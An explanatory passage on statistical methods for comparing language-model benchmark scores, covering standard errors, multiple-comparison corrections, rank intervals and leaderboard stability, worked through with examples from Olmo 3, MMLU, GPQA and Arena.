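A test with too few questions can also make a small lead look large. If one model is truly 2 points better on GPQA Diamond, a single comparison is statistically significant only if the observed margin is at least 5.6 points, so any significant result in that model's favour shows a lead at least 2.8 times the true one.

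With enough runs, even a tiny difference can become significant. Wang imagines two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of getting each of 100 true/false questions right. With one answer per question, the standard error of the margin is about 7 points, so a single comparison would tell them apart only by luck. Averaging enough answers would clearly show the 1-point lead. Yet if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%. A significant result shows that a gap probably exists, but the reader still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

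### Two versions of Olmo 3

A reader can use these formulas to test the two margins between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the largest reasoning model in *Olmo 3*. The newer version leads on MMLU (86.4% to 85.4%) but trails on GPQA (56.7% to 58.1%). The reader first has to check how many questions and runs each score is based on.

It is unclear which set of GPQA questions the scores cover. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) used the same evaluation harness as *Olmo 3* and ran its main GPQA test on all 448 questions, which suggests that *Olmo 3* did too. The number of runs is also unclear. *Olmo 3* labels its results for the 7-billion-parameter models as averages of three runs, but the table with the two larger models has no such label.

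On MMLU, a single run is enough to show that the 1.0-point lead is larger than the margin needed. For two models near 86%, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 0.29 points, so the margin needed is 0.6 points, or 0.8 without pairing. More runs would only lower these thresholds. If the harness averaged the 57 subject scores instead of all the questions, small subjects would count for more and the standard error would be somewhat larger. But it would have to be about 1.7 times as large to put the lead in doubt under the rule of thumb.

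For GPQA, there are four possible cases:

| | One run per model | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond set (198 questions) | 6.9 points needed | 6.0 points needed |
| Full set (448 questions) | 4.6 points needed | 3.1 points needed |

The figures for three runs are estimates based on the average run-to-run standard deviation that *Olmo 3* reports, 1.48 points. The older version leads by 1.4 points, less than half the lowest threshold. Another table in *Olmo 3* gives version 3.1 a GPQA score of 57.5%, which would reduce the lead to 0.6 points.

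This doesn't show that the two versions are equally good at GPQA. With one run on 448 questions, the 95% interval for the older version's lead goes from −3.2 to +6.0 points, so the newer version could be a few points better or several points worse. Even with unlimited runs, the threshold on the full set would fall only to about 2 points. It might fall further for this pair, because version 3.1 is version 3.0 with more training, and closely related models tend to miss the same questions.

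The MMLU result is good evidence that the newer model is slightly better than the older one at that kind of question. It is weaker evidence that the extra training caused the improvement, because retraining the model with a different random seed could change the score.

### What if only these questions matter?

Readers who care only about the questions in the test can ignore question-sampling noise. Wang accepts this for a driving theory exam with a published list of questions and for a set of important unsolved problems, but argues that most tests are meant to measure a broader ability.

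Another of Wang's examples has 100 true/false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so repeating the test would always give B a 2-point lead. But with a different set of 100 questions, either score would typically move by about 5 points, so the lead is almost no evidence of which model would do better on new questions.

Zhou reports separate intervals for the two purposes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a report from the US standards agency NIST that also treats accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on questions in general as separate quantities.

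For the two Olmo versions, considering only the GPQA questions in the test would lower the required margin to 4.1 points with one run per model and 2.4 points with three, both still larger than the 1.4-point lead. Nine runs per model would be enough to confirm a lead of that size on those questions. The smaller margin might reasonably suit a company that checks each product update against a fixed list of questions, but someone who wants to know which model is better at science needs the larger one.

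### Do the formulas work on short tests?

The 1.96 in these formulas comes from the bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using when a test has many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many AI tests are too short for this. They simulated thousands of test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. On 100-question tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often on shorter tests.

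The standard error formula fails most obviously when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 30 problems right on a mathematics contest, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, goes from 89% to 100%.

At 198 questions, the choice of interval makes little difference for a model in the middle of the scale. For 158 correct answers, the usual interval is 74.2% to 85.4% and the Wilson interval is 73.7% to 84.8%. Both are about 11 points wide. The warning matters more for a single MMLU subject with 100 questions, or for a model that gets nearly everything right.

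The Wilson interval applies only to single scores. For paired comparisons on short tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard methods they tried also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the two models' results. The exact version of McNemar's test also doesn't assume a bell curve, but it gives only a p-value, not a range for the size of the gap.

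Wang accepts the bell curve for tests with more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues set no cutoff, because the number needed depends on the situation. The alternatives to the bell curve take almost no extra computing, so an evaluator with a short test has little reason to avoid them.

### Are the usual standard errors too small?

Messing argues that the usual standard errors leave out noise from choices such as the wording of the prompt and the model that judges the replies. Adding questions doesn't reduce this noise, so a longer test can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. In two applications where language models judged safety or political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

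The problem was much milder on MMLU, which is scored without a judge. In an experiment with 200 MMLU questions, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. The usual 95% intervals were clearly too narrow only at the two smallest budgets, where they contained the true value 91% and 93% of the time.

That percentage is low partly because there were few questions, which made question-sampling noise much larger than the effect of wording. The models' average scores still varied by 1.4 points across the four prompts, from 83.9% to 85.3%. If it favoured one model, a wording effect of that size would matter much more on the full MMLU, where a margin of about 0.5 points can be significant.

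The result also depends on which prompts count as reasonable. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many replies to it ran out of space. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Some published intervals are even narrower than the usual ones because they include only run-to-run noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, such intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for differences between tasks and between the programs that operate the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict test, but intervals based only on reruns are still best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

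In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) found that repeated results on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and on Toolathlon, a set of tasks for AI agents, varied more than simple coin-toss calculations predict (overdispersion). A statistical model that allowed for the extra variation fitted the results much better, and they found that standard approaches substantially underestimate the uncertainty. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, so the finding matters mainly for close comparisons. Neither test is multiple choice, and the effect may be smaller on tests that are.

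Extra variation is most damaging when it affects many questions at once. If the n marks within a run have an average correlation of c beyond what the questions themselves explain, the run-to-run variance is 1 + (n − 1) × c times the value given by the formula for independent questions. On GPQA Diamond, a correlation of just 0.01 would nearly triple the variance and raise a standard deviation of 2.2 points to 3.8. The paired standard error from a single run would not reflect this increase.

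### Mismatched settings

These methods measure only random error. If a length limit cuts off some of one model's replies and lowers its MMLU score by 2 points, the other model's resulting 2-point lead will be about seven standard errors and look convincing. Adding questions would make this false result look even more certain.

Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores that Meta published for nine models in its Llama 3 report, but couldn't tell from the table whether Meta had tested every model itself or copied some scores from other developers. A significance test can't correct for differences between those sources in prompts, token limits or answer extraction.

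The comparison between the two Olmo versions doesn't have this problem, because the Allen Institute tested both with the same harness and settings. The newer version's lead on MMLU could still depend on the prompt, and only a test with another prompt would show whether it does.

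## What can be concluded when many models or many benchmarks are compared?

Developers usually publish results as a table, with a column for each model and a row for each benchmark. A lead that is too small to mean much on one benchmark can look convincing if the same model also leads on several others. The simplest way to read the table is to count how many benchmarks each model wins.

### Counting wins

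Suppose two equally good models take eight independent tests and never tie. Each test is then like a coin toss, and the chance of a split of 6 to 2 or a more uneven one is

2 × (28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 256 = 28.9%

Eight tests between two models can produce 256 sequences of wins. A given model wins exactly six tests in 28 of them, seven in 8 and all eight in 1. These counts double because either model could be ahead. If each model is equally likely to win each test, a split of at least 7 to 1 happens 7.0% of the time, so only winning all eight (0.8%) meets the usual 5% standard.

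The tests in a real table aren't fully independent. If the evaluator's prompt happens to suit one model, that model may win several tests for the same reason, which makes lopsided splits between equally good models even more common.

Counting wins also ignores the size of the margins. A model that wins six of eight tests by 0.2 points each and loses the other two by 4 points each has a 6 to 2 record, but its average score is 0.85 points lower than the other model's.

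### How averages cancel noise

An average takes the size of each margin into account. It also cancels some of the noise, because a lucky score on one test often offsets an unlucky score on another. If the errors on k tests are independent,

standard deviation of the average = √( σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ² ) ÷ k

where σ₁ to σₖ are the standard deviations on the individual tests.

In *H-Scale*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while testing ways to compress two Qwen3 models. They ran 13 versions of each model three times, using five tests for one model and eight for the other. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of a version's score on a single test had a median of 0.39 points and a maximum of 1.00. For a version's average score across tests, the median was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.37. The formula predicts 0.14 for the average of eight tests that each have a standard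 deviation of 0.39, and 0.17 for the average of five.

GPQA scores varied surprisingly little in these experiments. Their standard deviation averaged 0.33 points over the 13 versions, compared with 1.48 in *Olmo 3*, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it had been 1.48, with the other seven tests at 0.39, GPQA would have accounted for two thirds of the variance of the eight-test average.

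A single test can also account for most of the difference between two average scores. Adding the H-Scale method to a simple form of compression raised the average over eight tests from 64.04 to 64.78. GPQA rose by 5.17 points and the other seven tests by only 0.11 on average, so GPQA contributed 0.65 of the 0.74-point gain.

Yu and colleagues argue that gains like this are real because they are large compared with the run-to-run variation in the averages. That comparison leaves out question-sampling noise, which matters a lot on a short test like GPQA. The compressed model scored 2.3 points higher on GPQA than the uncompressed original, which suggests some luck with the questions. But H-Scale raised the GPQA score with all six compression methods, by 1.4 to 5.2 points. This is some evidence of a real effect, though all six results come from the same model and the same questions.

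### Why the top score is probably too high

The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, whether an evaluator is choosing among prompts for one model or ranking many models. Suppose 20 equally good models take GPQA Diamond once, and each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.2 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be 4.1 points (1.87 standard deviations) above the models' shared true average and about one point above the second-highest score.

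This effect is much smaller when one model is far ahead, because it would have come first even with an unlucky run. It is largest when many models are nearly tied, which is also when readers most want to know which one ranks first. Messing warns that developers can exploit measurement noise. They could, for example, test many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

An evaluator can remove the run-to-run part of this bias by retesting the leading models and reporting only the new scores. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests another option, ranking models by the lower end of their confidence intervals. Suppose model A scores 81.0% in one run with a standard error of 2.2 points, and model B averages 80.0% over four runs with a standard error of 1.1. The lower ends of their 95% intervals are 76.7% and 77.8%, so model B ranks first. This method makes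 a model less likely to rank first because of one lucky run, but it also lowers a new model's rank just because it has been tested less.

### Too many comparisons

Comparing ten models with each other takes 45 pairwise comparisons, and comparing 15 takes 105. If ten models are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, on average about two of the 45 comparisons will be significant by chance. The probability of finding at least one false difference is about 63%.

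Statisticians correct for this by requiring smaller p-values. Holm's method sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 ÷ K, the second with 0.05 ÷ (K − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value over its limit, and only the p-values before that one count as significant. This keeps the chance of finding even one false difference at 5% or less, however the tests are related.

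The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It sets a limit of 0.05 × i ÷ K for the i-th smallest p-value, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. It allows some false differences but is designed to keep their expected share of all reported differences at 5% or less.

With four models there are six pairs. These invented p-values show how the methods differ:

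| p-value | Limit without correction | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.600 | 0.05 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant pairs** | **5** | **2** | **4** |

Holm's method suits an announcement that one model beats another, where a single false claim would matter. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first look at a large table, when the evaluator plans to recheck the interesting differences.

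Either correction makes small gaps harder to confirm. For two models near 80% on GPQA Diamond, the rule of thumb from the previous section requires a margin of 5.6 points. When all 105 pairs among 15 models are compared, Holm's limit for the smallest p-value raises that to 9.9 points. An evaluator who only wants to compare one new model with 14 rivals can plan just those 14 tests, which lowers the required margin to 8.3 points.

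In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) used such a correction on a multiple-choice test of figures of speech in Morocco's Arabic dialect. One example is "cut from a tree", which describes someone with no family. Sixteen models chose between a literal English translation and one that gives the intended meaning, for 423 standalone expressions and 1,801 sentences containing figures of speech. The researchers compared every pair of models with McNemar's test, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

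Most of the differences were significant, but those between models with nearly equal scores were not. Such models may still differ in ability, because the test could easily miss a real gap of two or three points. By the rule of thumb, the gap between two models scoring near 50% on the 423 expressions must be about 4.8 points to be significant, even before any correction.

More pairs of models differed significantly on the sentences than on the isolated expressions. R'baiti and colleagues suggest that context helps separate the models. The larger number of questions could also explain much of the difference, since it lowers the margin needed for significance to about 2.3 points.

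The correction can't show why two scores differ. One Jais model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 3.8% on the expressions, where guessing would give about 50%. With six solved examples in the prompt, it scored 50.1%. The model may have replied in a form the harness couldn't read. If so, its significant deficits are weak evidence of how well it understands Darija.

### Rank intervals and tiers

A leaderboard normally gives each model a single rank, but it can give a range instead. To find a model's rank interval, the evaluator tests it against each of the others and counts how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. Among M models,

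best possible rank = 1 + number significantly better

worst possible rank = M − number significantly worse

In a comparison of 15 models, if 3 are significantly better than a given model and 8 are significantly worse, that model ranks between 4th and 7th.

Some evaluators prefer to sort models into tiers, but the boundaries aren't always clear. Suppose models A, B and C score 80%, 77% and 74%, and only margins of at least 4 points are significant. A is significantly better than C, but B can't be separated from either of them. Putting B in A's tier implies that it is better than C, and putting it in C's tier implies that it is worse than A. Rank intervals avoid this problem by giving A a rank of 1 or 2, B a rank from 1 to 3, and C a rank of 2 or 3. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly treats the order of two models as unresolved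 if the interval for their difference contains zero.

The width of a rank interval depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, showed this with results for 15 models on MMLU. The data covered 57 subjects, with 100 questions from each and 100 versions of the prompt. The models' average scores were the same in all three analyses:

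| One observation is | Observations | Resulting ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 570,000 | Every model has one exact rank |
| A model's average on one subject | 57 | Many intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |
| A model's average with one prompt | 100 | Much the same as with single answers |

The first analysis greatly understates the uncertainty for most purposes, because it counts 100 answers to the same question as 100 separate pieces of evidence. The other two show that the gaps between models vary more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt. The results were similar when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 prompts, so having fewer subjects than prompts doesn't fully explain this.

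Treating subjects as the observations makes sense for someone who wants to know how the models would rank on subjects outside MMLU. It assumes that the 57 subjects are like a random sample of all subjects, which is doubtful because the test's creators chose them. Someone who cares only about those 57 can use the questions as the observations and will get narrower intervals.

The models often could not be ranked at all within a single subject. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. The models may be equally good at virology, but 100 questions are also too few to reveal modest differences. Dropping such subjects can make the overall ranking clearer, but the evaluator would be choosing which to drop after seeing the results. Neuhof and Benjamini allow for this by assigning 30% of the 5% error rate to choosing the subjects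 and 70% to ranking the models.

They also tried ignoring gaps of less than 2 points, which they considered too small to matter in practice. They then tested whether one model was more than 2 points better than another, not just better. With this rule, rank intervals overlapped even when they counted every answer as an observation. The 2-point limit is a matter of judgement, so evaluators should set it before looking at the scores.

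*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests methods for calculating rank intervals. A popular shortcut, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates the ranking. In simulations where some models were exactly tied, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests and Holm's correction. The bootstrap probably fails here because every resample is drawn from the observed scores, in which one of the tied models is ahead by luck.

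### How stable are rankings?

Studies of ranking stability seem to disagree. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, most of which were not multiple choice, and the scores of different models often overlapped. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini outscored its closest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of head-to-head runs. In a separate comparison of reasoning methods using one small model, the best method beat the runner-up in only 77% of runs. Running each system only once could therefore easily give the wrong order.

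The 88% figure is the chance that o4-mini outscores Haiku when each is run once, not the chance that it is the better model on this task. If the scores follow a bell curve, an 88% win rate implies a gap of about 1.7 run-to-run standard deviations. With 30 runs of each model, that gap is more than six standard errors, so o4-mini is almost certainly better on those questions. Averaging four runs of each would rank the two models correctly about 99% of the time and the two reasoning methods about 93% of the time.

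The rankings in the study by Buran and Čadek look much more stable, with the correlation of at least 0.995 mentioned earlier. But that correlation appears to compare rankings from different statistical analyses of the same results. If so, allowing for the extra noise hardly changes the estimated order, but a new set of runs could still produce a different one.

Even if it did compare separate runs, such a high correlation could hide changes at the top. The usual rank correlation is

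1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ ( n × (n² − 1) )

for n models. Suppose first and second place swap in a list of 20 models, and so do two other neighbouring pairs. Six models have each moved one place, so the sum is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 7,980, or 0.995. The leader has changed, but the correlation is still almost perfect because distant models have kept their order.

The *ReasonBENCH* results show the same pattern within one study. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.76 over the six tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 came second with 0.65, and DeepSeek R1 scored only 0.23. Differences this large clearly separate a strong model from a weak one. In the middle, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini scored 0.57 and 0.56 with overlapping confidence intervals, so the study can't show which of the two is better.

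*Beyond Isolated Dots* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models on building tables from long documents. In a bootstrap analysis, the models' ranks shifted by less than one place on average. But the top three scores were 42.7, 42.0 and 42.0, so a shift of one place could change the winner. The simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest that a bootstrap may make nearly tied models look easier to rank than they are.

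### What public leaderboards show

Most leaderboards still give each model a single rank. But Arena, which ranks chat models by users' votes between pairs of replies, publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which is the range of ranks the model could plausibly hold.

Neuhof and Benjamini compared Arena's ranges with their own for 45 models, using a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes. Their ranges, which include Holm's correction, matched Arena's for about half of the models and were wider for the rest. This suggests that Arena's ranges are slightly too narrow, though they are much more informative than a single number.

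First place on such a leaderboard can depend on a few votes. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM Research found that removing just two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. On another platform, MT-bench, it took removing 2.74% of the ratings. The two-vote result shows that the top two models were almost exactly tied, which a leaderboard could report by listing them as joint first. It doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable, because removing two votes at random would probably have had no effect.
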